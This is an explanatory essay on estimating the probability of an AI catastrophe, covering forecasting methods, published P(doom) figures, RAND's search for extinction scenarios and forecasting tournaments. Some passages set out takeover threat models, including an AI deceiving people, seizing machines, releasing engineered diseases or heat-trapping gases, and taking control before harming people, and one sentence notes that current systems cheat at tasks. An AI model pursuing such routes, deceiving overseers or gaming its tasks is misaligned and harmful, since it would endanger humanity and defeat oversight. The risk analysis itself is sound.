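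The formula sets no minimum, such as 1%. Someone can reasonably reach a very low probability with several good arguments, provided each would still hold if the others failed. "AI has no goals", "AI will do what we tell it" and "we could always switch it off" could all fail together if someone built a system that pursued its own goals and was good at hiding them, so they are not independent.

Failed predictions of doom are evidence too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill people in that decade, but far fewer. If experts are unreliable when they call something impossible, they are also unreliable when they call it inevitable, and a sceptic can fairly use cases like this to lower her estimate of the risk that remains if her own argument fails.

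Failed predictions of extinction are weak evidence, since only survivors can check them. Failed predictions of famines and wars are more informative, because people would have survived to see them come true. They show that people who predict disaster often overlook how others will respond, and people who predict an AI catastrophe may be making the same mistake.

### Near-certainty of doom

Published lists of P(doom) figures put Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy between 99.9% and 99.999999%. These figures are easier to judge as chances of survival. Yudkowsky's is less than one in 20. Yampolskiy's is between one in 1,000 and one in 100 million, a 100,000-fold range.

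The upper end of Yampolskiy's range, 99.999999%, has the same problem as a denial that puts the risk at one in 100 million. Suppose his argument for doom has only a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and humanity has an even chance of surviving if it is. The chance of survival is then at least one in 200, so the probability of doom can't be higher than 99.5%. For it to reach 99.999999% with the same even chance of survival, the chance of a flaw could be at most one in 50 million.

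His estimate covers the next hundred years, which makes it a little easier to defend. A constant risk of 5% a year compounds to 99.4% over a century. But reaching 99.999999% would take a risk of about 17% every year, with no improvement in safety and no decision to stop. Anyone who predicts this should allow for the chance that something will change.

Yudkowsky's figure is less extreme and harder to rule out by arithmetic alone. If his argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and humanity has an even chance of surviving in that case, the probability of doom is at most 95%. To go higher, he has to be more than 90% sure of a long argument about systems that nobody has built yet, or think that humanity would probably die out even if he were wrong. More than a quarter of the "sure things" in Tetlock's study didn't happen, so either view needs a good deal of support.

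P(doom) also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person could be 99% sure that the title is right and still think there is a 30% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building such an AI. If AI could cause a catastrophe in no other way, this person's overall P(doom) would be about 69%. Someone whose P(doom) is above 95% must therefore also be very confident that governments and companies won't stop in time, and Tetlock's experts found predictions about politics difficult.

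### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Most denials depend on a general view of what AI is. In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to test a denial by looking for specific ways AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project because he was sceptical of the danger, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025).

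The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if the survivors could rebuild the population, which might take only a few thousand people.

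They examined three methods:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland.
- **Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
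- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They wrote of engineered diseases that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports. They called heating the planet a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but were unsure what AI would contribute. They also noted that the methods could work together. A disease wouldn't have to kill as many people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered.

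The team thinks none of this could happen by accident. An AI system would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary machines, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks a system without all four would fail, but that people could plausibly build one with all four, even without meaning to. Multiplying four small probabilities together would be a mistake, because a system clever enough to deceive people on this scale might also be clever enough to take control of factories and power stations.

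So the team began sceptical and concluded that extinction would be "very hard—though not completely out of the realm of possibility". They gave no probability, and Vermeer doubts that such figures help policymakers much. Their work gives a sceptic good reasons to think that killing literally everyone is harder than many people suppose. It doesn't support a probability of zero, and it would be hard to derive anything like one in a billion from it, since the team couldn't rule out two of the three methods.

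The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns about such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the search was too narrow, because a superintelligent system need not limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. Rutherford made the same mistake of considering only known methods, which can't rule out others.

Their other objection is that an AI system could take control first and decide what to do with people later. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An attacker may need to kill very few people to take over a country. The comparison is limited because Germany also had an army on Dutch soil. The critics call their scenario speculative, but a permanent loss of control would be an AI catastrophe even if everyone survived, and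 the RAND team didn't study how likely such a loss is.

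## Why "not zero" does not show that a risk is large

A sceptic who concedes that the probability of an AI catastrophe is above zero can consistently think the risk is small. Cromwell's rule allows any credence above zero, so anyone who thinks the risk is large has to argue separately for its size.

In one online discussion of AI safety, a commenter guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in 10 million. One reasonable objection to that figure is that the thinking behind it may be flawed. Saying that extinction is possible doesn't count against the figure, because any probability above zero already allows for it.

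### The basic argument for AI safety

The philosopher Richard Y Chappell started that discussion. He often can't tell whether colleagues who dismiss AI risk think its probability is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway, and he finds both views unreasonable. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tried to make the case for concern with as few assumptions as possible. In a shortened form, his premises are:

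1. It is only a matter of time until humanity develops superintelligence. Nothing rules it out in principle, and we shouldn't assume that social or political obstacles will prevent it. Reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose control of their future.
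4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.

He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

The 1% is the probability of superintelligence, so the probability of a catastrophe within five years could be much lower. If "can't be confident" means humanity would have a 10% chance of not surviving, the risk from superintelligence over that period is 0.1%. If it means a 1% chance, the risk is 0.01%, which is the limit Yann LeCun gave for his estimate. A person could therefore accept Chappell's 1% and still be about as sceptical as LeCun.

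Over a longer period, the 1% matters much less. If superintelligence will arrive eventually, the eventual risk is roughly the chance that humanity wouldn't survive it, whether it arrives in five years or fifty. The 1% is meant to show that the problem is urgent.

"Only a matter of time" is a stronger claim than "possible in principle", because many things are possible that nobody will ever build. Chappell softened his claim when readers questioned him, saying that if superintelligence doesn't come within a century, it is more likely to be unachievable.

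### Where the 1% comes from

Chappell's phrase "should allow at least a 1% chance" could mean that a reasonable person may go as high as 1%, or that no reasonable person may go lower. His argument requires the second reading, which uncertainty alone can't establish. Superintelligence can arrive for the first time in only one five-year period. If uncertainty alone justified giving every such period 1%, the next 505 years would contain 101 periods with a total probability of 101%. Somebody who gives the next five years 1% needs a reason to think superintelligence is more likely to first arrive then than in most other five-year periods.

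An AI researcher who commented on the argument made a similar objection. Superintelligence could come in any of a great many decades, the researcher said, so the prior for any one of them is far below 1%, and only evidence could raise it. The researcher saw little such evidence, because language models lacked abilities that a general intelligence would need, such as working out what they couldn't do and learning it efficiently. The researcher added that fast early progress could mislead people. Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, and nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another century.

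Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely than usual in a decade that follows surprising progress, when many experts think more of the same could soon produce it. Lovelace should also have thought rapid progress more likely in her time than in most others, he said, even if she was 99% sure that it would soon stall. He then asked readers to imagine a list, made at the end of history, of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thought the present would surely be on it. If superintelligence is equally likely to follow any of the 100, there is a 1% chance that it will follow the present one.

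Another commenter started from a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, spread it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and divided by five to be cautious, which left 0.5% for the next decade. This person still thought 0.5% worth worrying about, but it is well below Chappell's minimum of 1% within five years. Each calculation is reasonable given its starting point, which is a guess.

The evidence about AI progress is a better reason to accept the 1%. In a 2022 exchange with Steven Pinker and others, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that larger models would stop failing at simple sums. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says that GPT-4 could add two and one, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. He adds that nobody has a compelling argument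 for placing the limit of AI's abilities at any particular level, such as just below ours. He is right, but not knowing where the limit lies doesn't make it likely to be far above our level.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi finds even this record unpersuasive. She calls claims that AI will be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless" because they depend on machines that can build smarter machines, and nobody can specify the operations that would require. Her colleague Olle Häggström objects in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström 2026) that, by this standard, nobody could reasonably forecast any invention until somebody had more or less invented it. He quotes the essayist Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age forecaster who could describe the wheel would already know how to build one. Hattiangadi is right that the forecasts involve speculation, but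 the lack of a blueprint doesn't make the probability lower than 1%.

Some people who work on AI safety give probabilities far above 1% for outcomes much worse than the arrival of superintelligence. Wennerberg (2026) quotes two of them in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, put the chance at "maybe 20%" that AI systems with the wrong goals would end normal life for his readers within a year, by killing or enslaving them or through side effects such as war. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. People who were already worried about AI are more likely to choose such jobs, so these figures alone are weak evidence. But together with the progress in mathematics and the forecasts of November 2026, they make it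 hard to defend a probability below 1% for superintelligence within five years.

Chappell's second premise has less support. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This shows that the worry is common among people who know the technology. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the researchers were judging arguments rather than reporting experience. Chappell's third premise, about gradual loss of control, describes a possibility, and he offers no evidence of how likely it is. The fourth is a rule about what to do, so evidence about AI could not confirm or refute it.

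The AI researcher also denied that a 1% chance would settle what to do. Companies, universities and some governments already work on AI safety, and the researcher doubted that anybody could usefully study the dangers of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone who put the risk at 20% could raise the same objections to spending more money on the problem.

### Why ignorance does not give a number

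Chappell lists breakthroughs and his critic lists decades, and both treat the items on their lists as equally likely. They are using the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. It works well for a die, because the six faces are alike and there is one obvious way to list the results.

The future of humanity has no such obvious list of outcomes. In another online exchange, someone argued that nobody can predict what happens after AI transforms the world, so we should give survival a 50% chance. A critic answered that the same reasoning could make every number of survivors equally likely, or give each person a separate 50% chance of living. The table applies the principle to a population of 8 billion, with the outcomes divided in several ways.

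| Outcomes treated as equally likely | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives, or it doesn't | 1 in 2 |
| Extinction, survival under AI's control, or survival in control | 1 in 3 |
| 100 different scenarios, one of which is extinction | 1 in 100 |
| Every number of survivors from 0 to 8 billion | About 1 in 8 billion |
| Every possible combination of who lives and who dies | A decimal that starts with about 2.4 billion zeros |

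The rows contradict each other, and a person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one to another, so ignorance can't justify any of these numbers. Even rejecting the last row requires some knowledge of the world. That row treats each death as independent of the others, but we know that a war or a disease that kills one person is likely to kill others too.

People may follow the principle without noticing. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, a 2018 blog post, quotes Pinker's warning that people may think two scenarios equally probable if they are equally easy to imagine. A vivid film about killer robots could raise someone's estimate of the risk this way without giving them any evidence.

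Alexander himself used the principle in 2023. He wrote that if you know nothing about whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other number needs a specific argument. But if you then hear that every bloxor is greeblic, plonkic or drovic, the principle gives "greeblic" a probability of one third, even though you still don't know what any of the words mean. So 50% also needs an argument that yes and no are the right two possibilities to weigh equally.

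### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander's example comes from *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the opposite mistake. The safe uncertainty fallacy, as he named it, is to reason that a situation is completely uncertain and "Therefore, it’ll be fine." If we had no idea what AI would do, we would have no grounds for expecting it to be harmless. Learning that the future is less predictable than they thought should make both confident optimists and confident pessimists less sure of their predictions.

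Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, and tried to work out how Cowen might have got from uncertainty to reassurance. His example was an alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody knows what the aliens want. You could list 100 possibilities (they are missionaries, they are scientists, they want uranium) and conclude that the chance they will kill us is only 1%. If you thought of another 100, the chance would halve. The result depends on how many possibilities you can think of, as it did in the table.

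Cowen may have meant that things rarely wipe out humanity, so we should start from a very low probability. Alexander answered that we have no record of starships arriving, or of AI more capable than people, from which to take such a probability. If AI counts as another major invention, the record is about 100 inventions and no extinctions. But Alexander said that if it counts as a more intelligent successor to our species, each earlier successor replaced its predecessor. Either comparison needs a defence before anyone can rely on the probability it gives.

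He also considered the idea that an unproven danger should be given a probability of zero. By his account, doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic found no study of whether the virus could spread between people, and told the public there was no evidence that it could. There was also no evidence to rule it out, and the virus did spread between people.

Cowen's essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) makes a more careful argument than the two-line fallacy. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, arguing that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to when people first used them. He thinks all specific scenarios are unlikely, and that people who argue about the future at length tend to become gloomier because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working. He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every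 other future people try to imagine, but he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

Cowen's case for going ahead with AI doesn't depend only on the risk being small. He believes the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people can't choose to stay in a safe present. He thinks a country that gave up AI would still face an unpredictable future, without AI's help against other dangers and perhaps with China in the lead. Alexander's reply doesn't quote Cowen's point about the safe present or his support for alignment work. In the summer of 2026, Cowen still thought that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI, as he wrote in The Free Press.

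*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* gives a sympathetic reading of Cowen, in which his main point is that our civilisation depends on taking an optimistic attitude to "Knightian" uncertainty and letting people act. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind to which people can't attach probabilities. A sensible person could adopt this optimistic attitude as a policy without believing that everything will be fine.

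Two problems remain. Every specific scenario can be unlikely without an AI catastrophe being unlikely overall, just as each lottery ticket is unlikely to win even when one of them probably will. Cowen also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, but he can't predict that if nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology.

Cowen's point about long chains of argument is stronger. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who worry about AI add "one dubious assumption after another", and Cowen says his own view is not far from this. If an argument has nine steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is only about 13%. But 13% would still be a very large risk of catastrophe, and the catastrophe could also happen in a way the argument doesn't describe. A nine-step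 argument that everything will go well has the same weakness.

People can give a number and defend it even when they are uncertain. In 2023, Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33%. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he now gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems nobody could stop would want to eliminate humanity. He says he is more worried because many current systems cheat at their tasks, and less worried because language models seem surprisingly friendly. A critic can dispute either point or the weight he gives it, but can't do this when someone says only that the risk is "distant" or "not zero".

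### Two burdens of proof

People who disagree about AI often disagree about who has the burden of proof. Under the rule "safe until shown dangerous", developers may continue unless somebody produces good evidence of harm. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* leans toward this rule, pointing out that people can imagine catastrophes from many technologies, including video games so absorbing that we stop having children. A society that refused every invention that could conceivably cause a disaster would never try anything new.

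Under the opposite rule, "dangerous until shown safe", developers have to make the case for safety first. *Taking AI risks seriously* defends a version of this rule, the precautionary principle. Under this principle, when the possible harm is immense, a plausible account of the danger is enough to justify caution, but a claim that the technology is safe needs much stronger support. Without some limit, anybody could use this rule to block anything by describing a bad enough disaster. This problem is related to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging.

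Criminal courts and drug regulators choose a default by asking which mistake would be worse and how hard it would be to correct. The default is not a judgment about probability. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent, but a juror who votes to acquit may think he is 70% likely to be guilty. A regulator who refuses to approve an untested drug may think it is probably harmless.

Two officials who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% could therefore support opposite rules if one cared most about preventing an irreversible loss and the other about the medical advances that a delay would hold back. Two people could also support the same rule even if one thought the risk was a thousand times higher than the other did.

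Confusion starts when someone treats a statement about whether a claim has been proven as an estimate of its probability. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes Cowen as saying that he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. Someone who put the probability at one in a million could say that, and so could someone who put it at 30%, since neither is convinced. Likewise, the risk could be tiny even if "nobody has shown that AI is safe".

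Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that Cowen has also been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias answers that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in Nvidia. This advice can be consistent with their worries. Someone who expects a 90% chance of a boom and a 10% chance of extinction has good reason to buy the shares, since they will pay off in the boom and no other investment would help after an extinction. Their portfolio would look much like that of someone who put the risk at zero.

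Both rules also leave open how much proof is enough. No developer can show that the probability of a catastrophe is exactly zero, so a regulator who demanded that would never approve anything. To apply "dangerous until shown safe", somebody has to set a maximum acceptable probability and find a way to estimate whether a particular system's risk is below it.

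## How to estimate and state the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened so far, so the observed frequency is zero, but that doesn't show that one is impossible. Statisticians have two standard rules for this situation, and both give answers above zero.

### What "it has never happened" supports

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the rule of succession in the eighteenth century. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every trial, and at the outset you think every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n trials without the event, the probability that it will happen in the next one is:

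1 / (n + 2)

The result is the same as if you had added two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't.

The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. After n trials without the event, you can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/n. If the chance were exactly 3/n, n trials would pass without the event only about 5% of the time, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05 when n is large.

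Both rules depend on what you count as a trial. In the table, each year is a trial, counted from three different starting dates. Here, modern AI begins in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

| Years without an AI catastrophe | Chance next year | Chance in the next 100 years | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (modern AI) | About 6% | About 87% | About 21% |
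| 70 (since researchers first used the name "artificial intelligence" for their field) | About 1.4% | About 58% | About 4% |
| 300,000 (human existence) | About 1 in 300,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

None of these rows is a sensible estimate. The rule of succession, applied at the start of 2012 with no earlier trials, would have given a 50% chance that AI would destroy humanity that year. The bottom row relies almost entirely on years in which there was no AI. All three rows treat next year as a repeat of earlier years, although the systems will be different. Laplace understood this kind of limitation. He used his rule to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, then added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what makes it rise.

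The rule of succession also depends heavily on its starting assumption that every chance is equally likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a medical example. Radiologists give 167 patients a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan, and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused one in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of succession puts the next patient's risk at about 0.6%, four times the risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior centred on the old agent's 0.15%, which gave a risk of 0.022%, or about 1 in 4,600, after the same 167 patients.

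Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. Casey certainly had the disorder if the test's false-positive rate was zero, but her chance of having it was only about 2% if the rate was at the upper limit given by the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues arrived at about 5%, using what they knew about the test and what medical experts told them. A deliberately high estimate of false positives had made the disorder look less likely, so they advised analysts to be candid about the whole range of uncertainty instead of choosing a "conservative" number.

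Fourteen years without an AI catastrophe count against some priors. Somebody who believed in 2012 that the risk was 10% a year should have put the chance of getting this far at only 23%. At 0.1% a year, that chance would have been about 99%, so somebody who held that view can learn almost nothing from the record. The record is also weak evidence about a danger that would begin only when AI systems became much more capable.

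Using past survival as evidence of safety is disputed, because survivors never observe their own extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom found this problem in a particle collider's safety case. On one view, survival therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence of safety. Others answer that people were more likely to be here if the risk was low. Smaller accidents avoid the problem because people survive to observe them, so a record of near misses with AI is more informative than the absence of extinctions.

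### Comparisons and scenarios

A forecaster can also look for a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question that their frequency can guide the estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had left the eurozone, but a forecaster could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

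People have tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. These comparisons give very different estimates, and none involves anything like losing control of a machine more capable than its makers. The probability of a large asteroid impact is easier to estimate because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between a chatbot's mistakes and a takeover by AI.

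Another method is to break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, estimating each one assuming the earlier steps have happened. Suppose you give a 50% chance that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful system by some date, 40% that it has dangerous goals if they do, 30% that it then escapes control, and 20% that nobody stops it before it causes a catastrophe. The product is 1.2%.

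Errors in the steps multiply too. Doubling every estimate would raise the answer to about 19%, and halving every estimate would lower it to 0.075%. The 1.2% also covers only one route to catastrophe. A system with no dangerous goals could help a small group seize permanent power, or people could gradually hand over control without any system escaping. If those routes add 2 percentage points, the total is about 3%, and the original calculation left out most of it.

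Engineers often draw such calculations as a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* lists fault trees alongside simple models, opinion polls and structured interviews with experts, and finds benefits and limitations in each. A fault tree is most useful for finding where two people disagree. If one person's total is 0.1% and the other's is 10%, they might differ over only one step.

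### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to forecast an AI catastrophe ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organisers, at the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to bring together two groups with different qualifications for predicting the future. The participants were 89 experts, many of whom studied particular dangers such as AI or nuclear war, and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events over a year or two.

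Participants first made their own forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups, before the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts and asked for new forecasts. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction, so participants could earn money by predicting what the others would say. They could also win prizes for persuasive explanations.

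The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing extinction at 0.38% by 2100 and 0.0001%, or one in a million, by 2030. The median AI expert put it at 3% by 2100.

The answers varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Seven of the 163 people who answered the question about 2100 gave exactly 0, and six of those seven were superforecasters. The seven may only have meant "negligible", but they could evidently have entered a tiny number instead, because another participant entered one in 100 billion.

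The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants also remembered careless answers from others, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

Four months of discussion barely changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians working methodically through the evidence. They think participants were probably looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, with little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. In a follow-up study, people worried about AI, who gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics,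 who gave 0.12%, also failed to persuade each other.

Scott Alexander asked in *The Extinction Tournament* whether such low figures should make him lower his own estimate of 33%. The answer depends partly on how accurate the forecasters were, and by mid-2025 there was some evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* on 38 questions that now had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

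This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, both were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended existing trends. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than those who did badly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

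The poor forecasts of AI progress weaken the 0.38% figure, because it rested partly on the expectation that AI would advance slowly. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can fully replace human labour, by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or a similar economic transformation would arrive by 2070, their probability of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that by spring 2026 the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that a majority of the institute's expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, they expect it around 2047. The two definitions of AGI differ, but that doesn't easily explain such a large change.

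### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but they think governments should ignore its figures. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, that a forecaster's number isn't a reason, and that no known method can justify a number for extinction caused by AI.

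They reject estimates from past events because there is no suitable reference class. Estimates from theory would need a reliable model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Nobody has such a model of how people will develop and govern AI. They say this leaves personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers", and in the tournament those judgments differed by a factor of 100 or more.

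None of the methods gives a precise answer, but they can still rule out some estimates. Fourteen uneventful years and the failure of many past predictions of doom count against a very high risk in the near future, while the chance of a flaw in any argument for safety counts against a risk as low as one in a billion. When opinions vary widely, a government can ask which policies would make sense at both 0.1% and 10%, as engineers do when they don't know how strong the next earthquake will be.

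Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use a good track record to decide whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first would need on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of a better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

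Those numbers are so large partly because most of the events in the example aren't rare. A better test would give both forecasters the same thousand questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%. About five of the events would happen, while the second forecaster would predict at least ten, and the first would get the better logarithmic score more than nine times in ten. The rule of three gives a simpler test. If somebody gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, 1% was probably too high. These tests can detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks, although distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion would take millions of questions.

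A harder objection to answer is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, and some of the people behind superforecasting partly agree. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that estimating extreme risks "never was the goal" of the programme, which used questions that would resolve quickly so that intelligence analysts could improve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called ordinary forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on those forecasts comes so slowly.

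Another objection is that the estimates are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. The logarithmic scoring rule also penalizes a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is too high, so an uncertain forecaster may choose the upper end of a range. These biases are plausible, but there are also biases toward low estimates. The superforecasters who gave the lowest risks had also underestimated AI progress the most. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates but set them aside because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

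The burden of proof doesn't affect the size of the risk. If no method can justify an estimate of 10%, none can justify 0% either. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point, asking whether uncertainty doesn't apply to low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about the probability of an unprecedented event. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader replied that those policies should also help if the risk is high.

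A stated probability of catastrophe needs some explanation, because one person may find the same number reassuring and another terrifying. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

### How people report very small probabilities

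The way a researcher asks for a small probability can greatly change the answer. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. They later asked members of the same group to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

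The answer format and the examples changed at the same time, so it isn't clear why the answers fell. Asking for a percentage may encourage people to pick a whole number between 1 and 99, while the examples may have led them to give very small figures. The lower answer isn't necessarily the true one. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but the organisers didn't run the same comparison on them.

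Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if its probability were 0, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. A person might therefore say "zero chance" in conversation and "1%" on a questionnaire without learning anything in between.

Morris suggests asking people to compare risks, for example whether an AI catastrophe by 2030 is more or less likely than their being struck by lightning. A reader of the proposal suggested working in powers of ten, where a person first chooses a broad band, such as 1–10% or 0.1–1%, and then a more exact figure within it. Both methods resemble Lindley's urn, and with either one, a person who says "0%" may realize that they don't mean it.

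### What a useful estimate includes

A probability is meaningless unless the reader knows what event it refers to. In June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reported that 272 experts had judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The study's definition of a catastrophe included any loss of more than $100 billion, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), so one very expensive software failure could qualify. The figures are therefore not estimates of P(doom). The tournament's definition of extinction, by contrast, was too narrow to include a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines.

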